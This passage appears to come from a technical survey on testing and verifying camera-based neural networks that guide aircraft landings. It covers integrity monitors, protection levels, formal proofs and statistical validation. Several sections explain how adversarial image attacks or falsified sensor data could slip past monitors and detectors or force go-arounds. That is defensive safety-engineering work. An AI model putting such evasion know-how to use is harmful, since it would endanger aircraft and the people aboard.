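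In one image, the network put the far end of the runway 184 metres closer than it was. No aircraft pose could make a runway of the known length look like that, so the residuals were large and the monitor rejected the result. When the team applied the same 184-metre error to every test image, the faulty cases were clearly separate from the normal ones.

That separation may not hold for every camera and distance. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels and a 3,000-metre runway 3,000 metres away, bringing the far end 184 metres closer moves its corners less than two pixels in the image. Most of that movement is vertical, and the solver can fit it by changing its height and pitch estimates. This leaves about half a pixel of extra width at the far end, which is less than the typical uncertainty of a single corner. The paper doesn't break down its results by distance or runway length, so testers should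 repeat the experiment with their own camera at several ranges.

### How false alarms add up

A false-alarm rate that looks tiny for one image can be unacceptable for a whole approach. If the monitor raises a false alarm on one image in 10,000, and any alarm ends the approach, the share of clean approaches that end in a go-around over 600 independent images is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{600} \approx 0.058$$

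That is 5.8%, or about one approach in 17. If one approach in 100,000 were under attack and the monitor detected every attack, it would still cause about 5,800 unnecessary go-arounds for each real detection, and crews would soon stop trusting it.

To limit false alarms to one approach in 1,000, the rate per image must fall to about one in 600,000. This raises the threshold for $s$ from 18.4 to 26.6. Since $s$ is a sum of squares, an error has to be only about 20% larger to reach the new threshold. This loss of sensitivity is modest, but only if the bell curve is still accurate for such rare errors.

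Small errors in the predicted uncertainty matter much more. Valentin and colleagues found their network slightly overconfident and suggested increasing its standard deviations by about 20%. Without that correction, $s$ would be 1.44 times too large on average. At the original threshold, the false-alarm rate would rise from one image in 10,000 to one in 600, and 63% of clean approaches would end in a go-around.

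Successive images are not independent in practice. If false alarms come in groups of ten, the same average rate of one in 10,000 affects only about 0.6% of approaches. Grouping also makes it less useful to wait for several alarms in a row, because one patch of glare can cause them all.

A better design would discard the rejected image, let the filter coast, and trigger a go-around only if rejections continue for, say, two seconds. Isolated false alarms would then do almost no harm. But an attacker could still force a go-around by making the corners inconsistent for two seconds, which may be easier than steering the aircraft to a chosen place.

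### Errors that fit another pose

The residual test detects corners that are inconsistent with each other, but it can't detect wrong corners that together match the view from another possible position. If the network's four corners are exactly where they would appear with the aircraft 10 metres farther right, the solver finds that false position, the reprojected corners match the network's, and the residuals are zero.

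Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the monitor gets weaker as the corner errors become more correlated, and that it cannot detect perfectly correlated ones. Ordinary faults can also cause such errors. For example, PASS can shift the stored runway coordinates, and if they all move by the same amount, the runway keeps its shape and the test passes.

Taking the aircraft's orientation from inertial sensors helps because the solver then has to find only three position coordinates, which leaves five spare measurements instead of two. The solver can no longer fit a sideways shift of all the corners by slightly changing the camera's orientation. But corners that fit a different position with the correct orientation still leave no residual.

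Detecting that error requires a sensor that measures position another way, such as a radio altimeter for height, or satellite navigation or a radio landing beam (ILS) for lateral position. The false ILS guidance flown in X-Plane shows that an attacker might disturb the beam as well. A second camera can detect a fault in the first, but both record the same painted runway. Other surveyed landmarks, such as approach lights, would be more useful if the attack left them unchanged.

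### Protection levels

A monitor that raises no alarm does not show how large an undetected error could be. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026) calculates a protection level, which is a bound on the position or orientation error that holds with a stated probability, even if the residual test has missed a fault. The system compares this bound with an alert limit, the largest error that is still safe. If the protection level is higher, the system declares itself unavailable, and an aircraft with no other guidance has to go around.

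For each corner that might be faulty, the method finds the direction of error that moves the estimated pose most while adding least to the residuals. It then works out how large such an error could be before the test would almost certainly detect it. For one pose coordinate $j$, the protection level is

$$\mathrm{PL}_j = g_j\,\lambda + k\,\sigma_j$$

Here $g_j$ is the pose error per unit of residual for the worst corner, and $\lambda$ is the largest residual that the test could miss with the permitted probability. The last term allows for ordinary noise, where $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation of the estimate and the permitted risk sets $k$.

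Bruvik and colleagues applied this to a simulated runway 50 metres wide and 3 kilometres long, with one pixel of noise on each corner coordinate. They assumed that each corner fails independently with a probability of one in 10,000. The total risk of exceeding the bound was one in 100,000. At a distance of 2 kilometres, the results were:

| Protection level at 2 km | Position and orientation from the camera | Orientation already known |
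|---|---|---|
| Along the runway | over 700 m | under 140 m |
| Sideways | between 24 and 52 m | about 2.5 m |
| Height | between 24 and 52 m | about 6 m |

The touchdown limits described earlier allow a single-aisle airliner to be up to 17 metres off the centreline. If that distance is used as the sideways alert limit, the camera alone would be unavailable at 2 kilometres, but it would be available if the orientation were known.

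The second set of results is optimistic because it treats the orientation as exact. A heading error of 0.1 degrees would shift the estimated lateral position by about 4 metres at that distance. The simulated camera also had a focal length of about 7,350 pixels. With the same pixel noise and a focal length of 2,000 pixels, the lateral protection level would be about 9 metres instead of 2.5.

At 1 kilometre, going from four keypoints to 30 along the runway edges reduced the protection level along the runway from over 400 metres to under 26. The camera in this test was 150 metres high, but a normal three-degree approach would put it at about 68 metres, where the result may be different.

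#### Why the bound may fail under attack

With four corners and an unknown orientation, the method can allow for only one faulty corner, because the other three are just enough to compute a pose. If failures are independent, the chance that exactly two corners fail together is about six in 100 million, small enough to ignore. But an attack that moves the near end of the runway shifts two corners at once, and its probability depends on the attacker.

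Bruvik and colleagues point out that without restrictions on the faults, the protection level would be infinite, since some errors can move the pose by any amount without leaving a residual. They designed the method for faults and leave measuring real failure rates to future work. Extra points along the edges let the monitor allow for more simultaneous faults, but they would help little if the network mistook a painted line for the runway edge, because every point on that edge would move together.

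### When no detector can find the attack

A better test on the same data may not solve the problem. Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic (2022), in *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems*, worked out conditions under which an attack can move a vehicle far from its intended path while escaping every possible detector. They compare a detector's chance of raising an alarm during an attack, $p_{\mathrm{TD}}$, with its chance of a false alarm, $p_{\mathrm{FA}}$. An attack is $\epsilon$-stealthy if every detector satisfies

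$$p_{\mathrm{TD}} \le p_{\mathrm{FA}} + \epsilon$$

at all times. If $\epsilon$ is 0.01, a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate would have at most a 6% chance of raising an alarm under attack.

Apart from some technical limits on how abruptly the vehicle and controller respond, the result requires the following:

- Without control, the vehicle is unstable, so some small disturbances grow without limit.
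- With the normal controller, the vehicle returns quickly to its intended state.
- The attacker knows how the vehicle moves and can replace the camera images.
- The attacker can also falsify the other sensor readings that the detector uses.

The attack is harder to detect if the attacker also has an accurate estimate of the vehicle's current state, but only when the vehicle's dynamics are nonlinear. The detector receives data that describe a vehicle behaving normally while the real one moves off course. A controller that corrects errors faster can make the attack harder to detect, because the small inconsistency at the start of the attack fades sooner.

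Khazraei and colleagues fed false images and false heading readings to a simulated car travelling at 25 metres per second. The car left the middle of its lane, but over 1,000 runs two standard detectors raised alarms no more often than they had before the attack. The paper also cites a detector that easily caught the painted-line attacks on a simulated road, but those attacks were not designed to avoid detection.

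The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so failing to meet one of them does not prove a system safe. Khazraei and colleagues say that a vehicle that is stable without control can have some protection, but they don't analyze this formally.

#### How far an aircraft on approach meets the conditions

An airliner is normally stable, so after a gust it tends to return to its previous speed and pitch without help. But it does not return to the runway centreline by itself. If its heading is 0.1 degrees off and nobody corrects it, an aircraft flying at 70 metres per second drifts about 7 metres sideways in a minute.

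The simulated car has the same weakness. In both cases the offset grows steadily rather than exponentially, which is the mildest form of instability. The paper's theorem for a linear feedback controller requires exponential growth, but the paper's broader definition of instability also covers steady drift. Some aircraft come closer to meeting the theorem's condition because a small bank slowly steepens by itself.

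The conditions on the attacker are much harder to meet. A pattern painted on the runway changes only the images and cannot adjust to the aircraft's motion as a computer inside the system could. The theorem therefore does not show that such a pattern could escape every detector. An intruder who controlled both the camera data and the other sensors would come much closer to meeting the theorem's assumptions.

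Even inertial sensors that are not under attack can miss a slow drift. Suppose the camera estimate stays on the centreline while the aircraft moves 10 metres to the left at a constant acceleration. Moving that far in 10 seconds takes an acceleration of 0.2 metres per second squared, which is 20 times the accelerometer error in the earlier example, so a comparison with the camera should reveal it. Over 60 seconds, it takes less than 0.006 metres per second squared, and the sensor's own error could hide the movement.

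## Searching for the worst case and counting failures

An attack designed to lower a frame score may have little effect on the landing. For example, a search that minimises IoU would select the earlier box that was centred but 1.5 times too large (IoU 0.44) over the box 10 metres to the side (IoU 0.64). If the system steers by the middle of the box, only the shifted box moves the aircraft off the centreline. Testing landings against only the attacks with the worst frame scores can therefore understate the risk.

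### Attacks tuned to the frame and to the whole drive

In *ADV3D*, Sarva, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured how much the aim of the search matters for a self-driving vehicle that uses lidar rather than a camera. They changed the shape of a vehicle ahead of it in simulated highway traffic, keeping the shape within the range of real vehicles. On ten scenarios, they compared searches that tried to worsen object detection, the prediction of other vehicles' movements, the comfort of the planned path, or all three.

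| Aim of the search | Detection score (average precision, %) | Lateral acceleration of the planned path (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.7 | 0.261 |
| Worse detection | 69.6 | 0.239 |
| Worse prediction | 83.1 | 0.254 |
| Less comfortable path | 86.7 | 0.324 |
| All three | 75.4 | 0.411 |

The shapes that harmed detection most had little effect on the planned path. Its lateral acceleration was slightly lower than without an attack, and its jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, rose slightly from 0.294 to 0.310 metres per second cubed. The shapes chosen to disturb the path hardly lowered the detection score but raised the lateral acceleration by about a quarter, to 0.411 metres per second squared. That is still a gentle manoeuvre, so the results rank the attacks but do not show that any of them was dangerous.

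In a larger test on 100 scenarios, Sarva and colleagues also tuned shapes in open loop, with the vehicle held to its recorded path, and then let the vehicle drive freely past them. For one driving system, these shapes raised lateral acceleration only from 0.194 to 0.207, while shapes tuned in closed loop raised it to 0.265. The difference was less clear for another system, where the open-loop shapes increased jerk from 0.315 to 0.424, almost as much as the closed-loop shapes did. That system's perception score improved slightly even though the ride became rougher.

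The closed-loop search looks for the shape $G$ with the highest total cost over the run:

$$\max_{G}\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} C_t(G)$$

The cost $C_t$ at each step combines the detection error, the prediction error and the discomfort of the planned path. This suits driving, where a swerve is bad whenever it happens, but a landing depends more on the last few seconds. A search for bad landings should therefore use the landing itself as its cost. Suppose one attack shifts the estimated position by 5 metres in all 600 images of an approach, and another shifts it by 10 metres in the last 80. The summed errors are 3,000 and 800 metres, so a search that maximised the sum would choose the 5-metre attack. But in the first-order model with an eight-second time constant, the 5-metre attack moves the touchdown by 5 metres, while the 10-metre attack moves it by 6.3 metres.

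### A score for the whole approach

Signal temporal logic is a notation for requirements on quantities that change over time, such as position or speed. Its main operators are "always" ($\mathbf{G}$) and "eventually" ($\mathbf{F}$), each with a time interval. A requirement that the aircraft's centre stay within 17 metres of the centreline during the last ten seconds before touchdown is

$$\varphi = \mathbf{G}_{[0,10]}\,\bigl(|y| \le 17\bigr)$$

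where $y$ is the true lateral position and time starts ten seconds before touchdown. Each run then has a robustness value, which measures how far it stayed from violating the requirement:

$$\rho = \min_{0 \le t \le 10}\bigl(17 - |y(t)|\bigr)$$

If the aircraft's largest deviation is 10 metres, $\rho$ is 7 metres, and if it is 20 metres, $\rho$ is −3 metres. A negative value means a violation. Because $\rho$ depends only on the largest deviation, an aircraft that is 10 metres off throughout has the same value as one that reaches 10 metres off only for an instant.

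For "eventually", the robustness value is the largest margin in the interval instead of the smallest. When a requirement joins several conditions with "and", its value is the smallest of theirs. The notation can also describe a correct response to an attack. For example,

$$\mathbf{G}\,\bigl(|\hat{y} - y| > 10 \;\Rightarrow\; \mathbf{F}_{[0,5]}\,\text{go-around}\bigr)$$

requires the aircraft to start a go-around within five seconds whenever the estimated lateral position $\hat{y}$ is more than 10 metres wrong.

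Combining conditions with different units can mislead a search. Suppose an aircraft is 14 metres off the centreline and descending at 3.7 metres per second, with limits of 17 metres and 5.1 metres per second. The margins are 3 and 1.4, so a search that compared the raw numbers would concentrate on the descent rate. But the position margin is 18% of its limit and the descent rate margin is 27%, so the aircraft is closer to violating the position limit. Testers usually scale each condition for this reason.

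### How the searches work

A falsification tool chooses settings such as the wind, the sun angle and the location of a pattern, simulates the approach and calculates the robustness value. It then uses the results so far to choose settings that may lower the value further, and stops when the value becomes negative or the time runs out. The Michigan landing study used a tool of this kind. With the robustness value, the tool can use a landing 16 metres off the centreline to find worse ones, whereas a pass/fail result would not distinguish that landing from a perfect one.

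The search method affects the computing time. Sarva and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each new shape from a statistical model of the earlier results, much as the search for missed runways did. On one scenario it needed 100 simulations and about 20 hours of graphics-processor time. Trying all 746 shapes in their library took 147 hours and lowered the detection score slightly less than Bayesian optimisation did.

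These methods perform poorly if the robustness value stays flat until a pattern starts to work, because nothing then guides the search towards the failure. A search that finds no violation may have missed one.

Adaptive stress testing treats the disturbances as a sequence of moves against the controller. At each step the search chooses a disturbance, and the simulator calculates the next state. The search aims for the highest total reward:

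- For each step before the end, the reward is $\log p(a)$, where $p(a)$ is the assumed likelihood of disturbance $a$.
- If the run ends in failure, there is no further penalty.
- If the run ends without a failure, there is a large penalty that grows with the distance from failure.

Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the likelihoods, so the search first looks for any failure and then for the most likely sequence that causes one. The search needs no model of the simulator's inner workings.

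### Stress-testing a taxiing network

In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer applied the method to a simulated Cessna 208B taxiing at 5 metres per second. A camera under the right wing took one image a second, which the software reduced to 8 by 16 grey pixels. A network with only 32 hidden neurons estimated the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading angle, and a simple rule turned these estimates into a rudder command. In 400 ordinary runs with various starting positions, times of day and cloud conditions, the aircraft was never more than about a metre from the centreline after 20 seconds.

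Searching over all 128 pixels separately would have been impractical. Instead, the researchers limited how much any pixel could change and had a neural-network verification tool find the change within that limit that altered the rudder command most. The search then only had to choose the direction and strength of the disturbance at each step. A failure meant going more than 10 metres from the centreline. With only full-strength disturbances to choose from, the results were:

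| Largest change to any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1 | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.020 | no failure, never more than 5 m off |
| 0.027 | no failure found |
| 0.028 | failure after 26 steps |
| 0.035 | failure after 21 steps |
| 0.040 | failure after 11 steps |

At a pixel limit of 0.040, turning the aircraft as far left as possible at every step was enough to force it off the taxiway. At 0.035 this failed, but a sequence that turned the aircraft right and then sharply left succeeded. With six disturbance levels to choose from, the search made the aircraft swing back and forth across the centreline until it left the taxiway. The strongest attack on each separate image was therefore not the strongest attack on the whole run at the same pixel limit.

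Random disturbances had much less effect. The researchers drew 5,000 at each step, within the limit of 0.035, and used the one that changed the rudder command most. The aircraft never went more than 5 metres off course, so a test with random image noise would have missed the failure.

The reconstructed images also show that the attack darkened the lines along the taxiway edges until they were hard to see, and made the aircraft cross the centreline in the gap between two dashes. When the researchers repeated the sequence from other starting points, the aircraft reached the taxiway edge only if it crossed the centreline at a gap.

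The search did not always find the most likely failure. With six disturbance levels at a limit of 0.035, it found a 46-step sequence that was much less likely than the 21-step sequence in the table, although the shorter sequence was still available. "Most likely" therefore means the most likely failure the search found.

The likelihoods assume that disturbances follow a bell curve, with small ones more common than large ones, and that the disturbance at each step is independent of the others. This model does not describe a painted pattern, which stays the same from one image to the next.

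### How many clean runs a claim needs

Finding a failure proves that it can happen but not how often it does. The runway detector that missed the runway at 57.2% of the positions chosen by a search had an estimated miss probability of 0.58% on ordinary approaches. To estimate a rate, a tester has to draw runs from a stated distribution instead of steering them towards failure.

Even then, a series of runs without a failure is weaker evidence than it seems. If the true failure probability is $p$, the chance that $n$ independent runs all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

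$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n} \quad \text{for large } n$$

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure probability |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000,000 | one in a million |

The 30 safe approaches in the Illinois landing study therefore leave room for a failure rate of almost 10%.

Regulators allow a chance of about one in a million that an aircraft touches down outside the position limits. If each simulated approach takes 86 seconds, three million approaches take about eight years on one computer running in real time, or a month on 100 computers. A single failure raises the number of runs required from three million to about 4.7 million. The runs also have to be independent samples of the conditions the claim covers, so three million approaches to one airport at noon provide no evidence about another airport at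 dusk.

### Rare failures and deliberate ones

Importance sampling can reduce the number of runs enormously. The tester draws conditions from a distribution $q$ in which failures are common, then weights each failure by how likely its conditions are under the real distribution $p$:

$$\hat{P}_{\text{fail}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\text{run } i \text{ fails}]\;\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

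Suppose an aircraft leaves the runway only when a gust from the left is more than 4.75 standard deviations above average, which happens on one approach in a million. Ordinary sampling needs about 100 million runs to estimate that probability with a standard error of 10%. If the tester instead draws the gusts from a bell curve centred on 4.75 standard deviations above average, half of the runs fail, and about 540 runs give the same standard error.

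The method can also produce an estimate that looks precise but is wrong. If an equally strong gust from the right causes an excursion too, the true probability is two in a million. The shifted bell curve almost never produces such a gust, so the estimate would stay near one in a million.

Wind and light have a natural distribution $p$ that testers can estimate from weather records, but attacks do not. An attacker chooses the pattern, the airport and the day, and may change all three after learning which patterns a system resists. Testers therefore cannot calculate the probability of an accident by weighting a list of simulated attacks.

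A tester can estimate the failure rate for a fixed attack under ordinary variations in wind, weight and light. Averaging over these conditions may understate the risk. Suppose a pattern causes excursions on half of all approaches in low sun and on none at other times. If low sun occurs 2% of the time, the average rate is 1%, but an attacker who waits for low sun can achieve a rate of 50%. Testers should therefore report the rate in the worst conditions as well as the average.

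Testers also need to fly the worst attack again with new random seeds. Suppose a system fails on 5% of its approaches without any attack, and a search tries 1,000 harmless patterns ten times each. At least one pattern will probably show four or more failures by chance, an apparent failure rate of 40% or higher. In new runs with that pattern, the system would fail about 5% of the time.

### Tests of a stated success rate

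*SAVER* (Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues, 2024) presents software that calculates how many simulations are needed to test a probability claim, then checks the claim against the results. One example uses TaxiNet images in a simulated Cessna. The aircraft started 5 metres from the centreline with its heading 10 degrees off. After 100 metres, it had to be within 1 metre of the centreline with a probability of at least 90%. Random noise disturbed every pixel of the reduced image.

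To estimate the whole distribution of final positions with an error of at most $\epsilon$ in any probability, the number of runs has to be

$$N \ge \frac{1}{2\epsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2}{\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is the permitted chance that the error is larger. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.001$, this gives 381 runs, which took two hours. TaxiNet did not meet the requirement. To include 90% of the measured positions, the band had to extend 1.9 metres to each side instead of 1. Because the permitted error was 10 percentage points, the true share inside that wider band could still be as low as 80%.

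The software's other method needs 126 runs and uses the largest deviation among them. It gave a band of 2.25 metres to each side, which does support a claim of at least 90%. The number of runs in the formula grows with the square of the precision, so an error of 0.1 percentage points takes 3.8 million runs.

The test checks the position only at the end of the 100 metres, so an aircraft that strayed far off course and returned in time would pass. The result is also a poor guide to attacks because the test uses random noise, and random disturbances were much weaker than chosen ones in the stress tests.

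In *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation*, Jiang and Yang (2026) use simulated landings to decide whether to approve or reject a controller. They start by treating every success rate as equally likely, and update this belief after each landing. They approve the controller when the probability that its true success rate is at least 95% reaches 0.95, and reject it when that probability drops to 0.05. Ten safe landings out of ten give a probability of only 0.43, while 200 out of 200 give more than 0.9999.

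Twelve versions of learned controllers each attempted between 30 and 100 landings. A safe landing had to meet limits on position, speed and pitch, with both landing legs on the ground. The decision rule, which used a 95% success target, rejected nine versions, approved one and left two undecided. One undecided controller succeeded in 95.7% of its landings, so it would have passed a simple comparison with the target, but the probability that its true success rate met the target was only 0.57.

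Jiang and Yang report that the approved controller, which had a success rate of 99.0%, passed after 74 landings. Under their rule, a controller should pass after 58 landings if it has no failures and after 92 if it has a single early failure, so the published counts should be treated with some caution. They don't measure how often the rule approves a controller that is below the target, which they leave for future work. This matters because checking after every landing gives a borderline controller many chances to pass.

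The simulation was two-dimensional and had no camera. Jiang and Yang stress that an approval holds only for the conditions assumed in the test, which did not include attacks. A 95% success rate is also far below what a landing system needs. Under the same prior belief, it would again take about three million runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that no more than one landing in a million fails.

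### Proof instead of sampling

Formal verification means trying to prove that a requirement holds for every state in a region, including those nobody has simulated. For a camera-guided aircraft, the proof needs a mathematical model of the image at each position, and it covers only the images the model can produce.

In *NNLander-VeriF*, Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022) built such a model from geometry. The image has 16 by 16 pixels, each black or white, and shows only the two long edges of the runway. They expressed the camera model as a neural network with fixed weights and joined it to the controller, a network with two layers of 128 neurons. The combined network calculates a pitch command directly from the aircraft's state.

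They then divided the possible states into 4,096 small cubes. They used a model of the aircraft's motion to calculate how much the command could vary within a cube without breaking the requirement, and an existing verification tool to check that the network stayed within that range. The published timings cover 100 random cubes and the first 500. Each cube took 76 seconds on average, so all 4,096 would take about three and a half days at that rate.

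The proof shows only that the aircraft does not enter one unsafe region, around a point 800 metres away and 200 metres up with the nose pitched by about 57 degrees. This is a much narrower requirement than a safe landing. The check covers 20 steps of a tenth of a second, or 50 metres of flight at the simulated speed of 25 metres per second. The aircraft always points towards the runway and controls only its pitch, so the proof does not cover lateral errors.

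It does not cover attacks either. The image model cannot represent a painted pattern, and Santa Cruz and Shoukry say that it cannot include image noise. They leave wind to future work. Larger images are also hard to handle because the camera network needs 68 neurons per pixel for each runway edge, or about 17,000 per edge at the image size they used and 71 million at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels.

A learned image model can represent more complicated scenes. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) trains a network, called a world model, to produce the camera image for each state of the vehicle. Verification software can then calculate a set that contains every state the closed loop can reach. The tests covered a braking car in the CARLA simulator and three standard control problems, including balancing a pole on a cart, but no aircraft.

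This world model is deterministic, so it produces exactly one image for each state. That makes the calculation easier, but the proof then covers a runway with only one fixed appearance. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) criticises such models for leaving out variation in the surroundings. It proposes an image generator with extra inputs, called latents, so that one state can produce many images. A proof would then cover every image generated from a chosen range of latents. Those images may not include attacks, because a generator trained only on ordinary runways probably cannot produce a pattern designed to mislead the network.

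Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, come closer to covering deliberate changes, but only for single images. Their method estimates the camera's pose from a black-and-white image of a flat object with a known shape, such as a traffic sign or a runway marking. An exact geometric model produces the ideal image for any pose, and a second network learns to work back from the image to the pose. The researchers test that network on a grid of poses and calculate a limit on its error everywhere between them:

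$$\epsilon_{\text{bound}} = (\eta + \delta)(L_1 L_2 + 1) + \epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the largest error on the grid, $\eta$ is the grid spacing, and $\delta$ is the greatest distance between two poses that produce the same image. $L_1$ and $L_2$ are the Lipschitz constants of the image model and the pose network, which bound how quickly their outputs can change. A finer grid tightens the limit, but a pose has six coordinates, so even a grid with ten values per coordinate requires a million images.

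The guarantee holds only if the whole object is visible and the real image differs from the ideal one by no more than a set amount of pixel noise. It covers differences within that limit whatever their cause, including small deliberate changes, but a painted line that alters many pixels would exceed the limit. Santa Cruz and colleagues extend the method to scenes with other objects by adding a detector that separates the known shape from its surroundings. They tested the pose estimates on real images of a traffic sign.

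A guaranteed limit on the pose error could replace the statistical part of the Illinois team's perception contract, which required only about 90% of estimates to lie in the permitted set. A proof for the whole approach would still have to show that the aircraft lands safely under every sequence of errors within the limit, including a steady bias as large as the limit.
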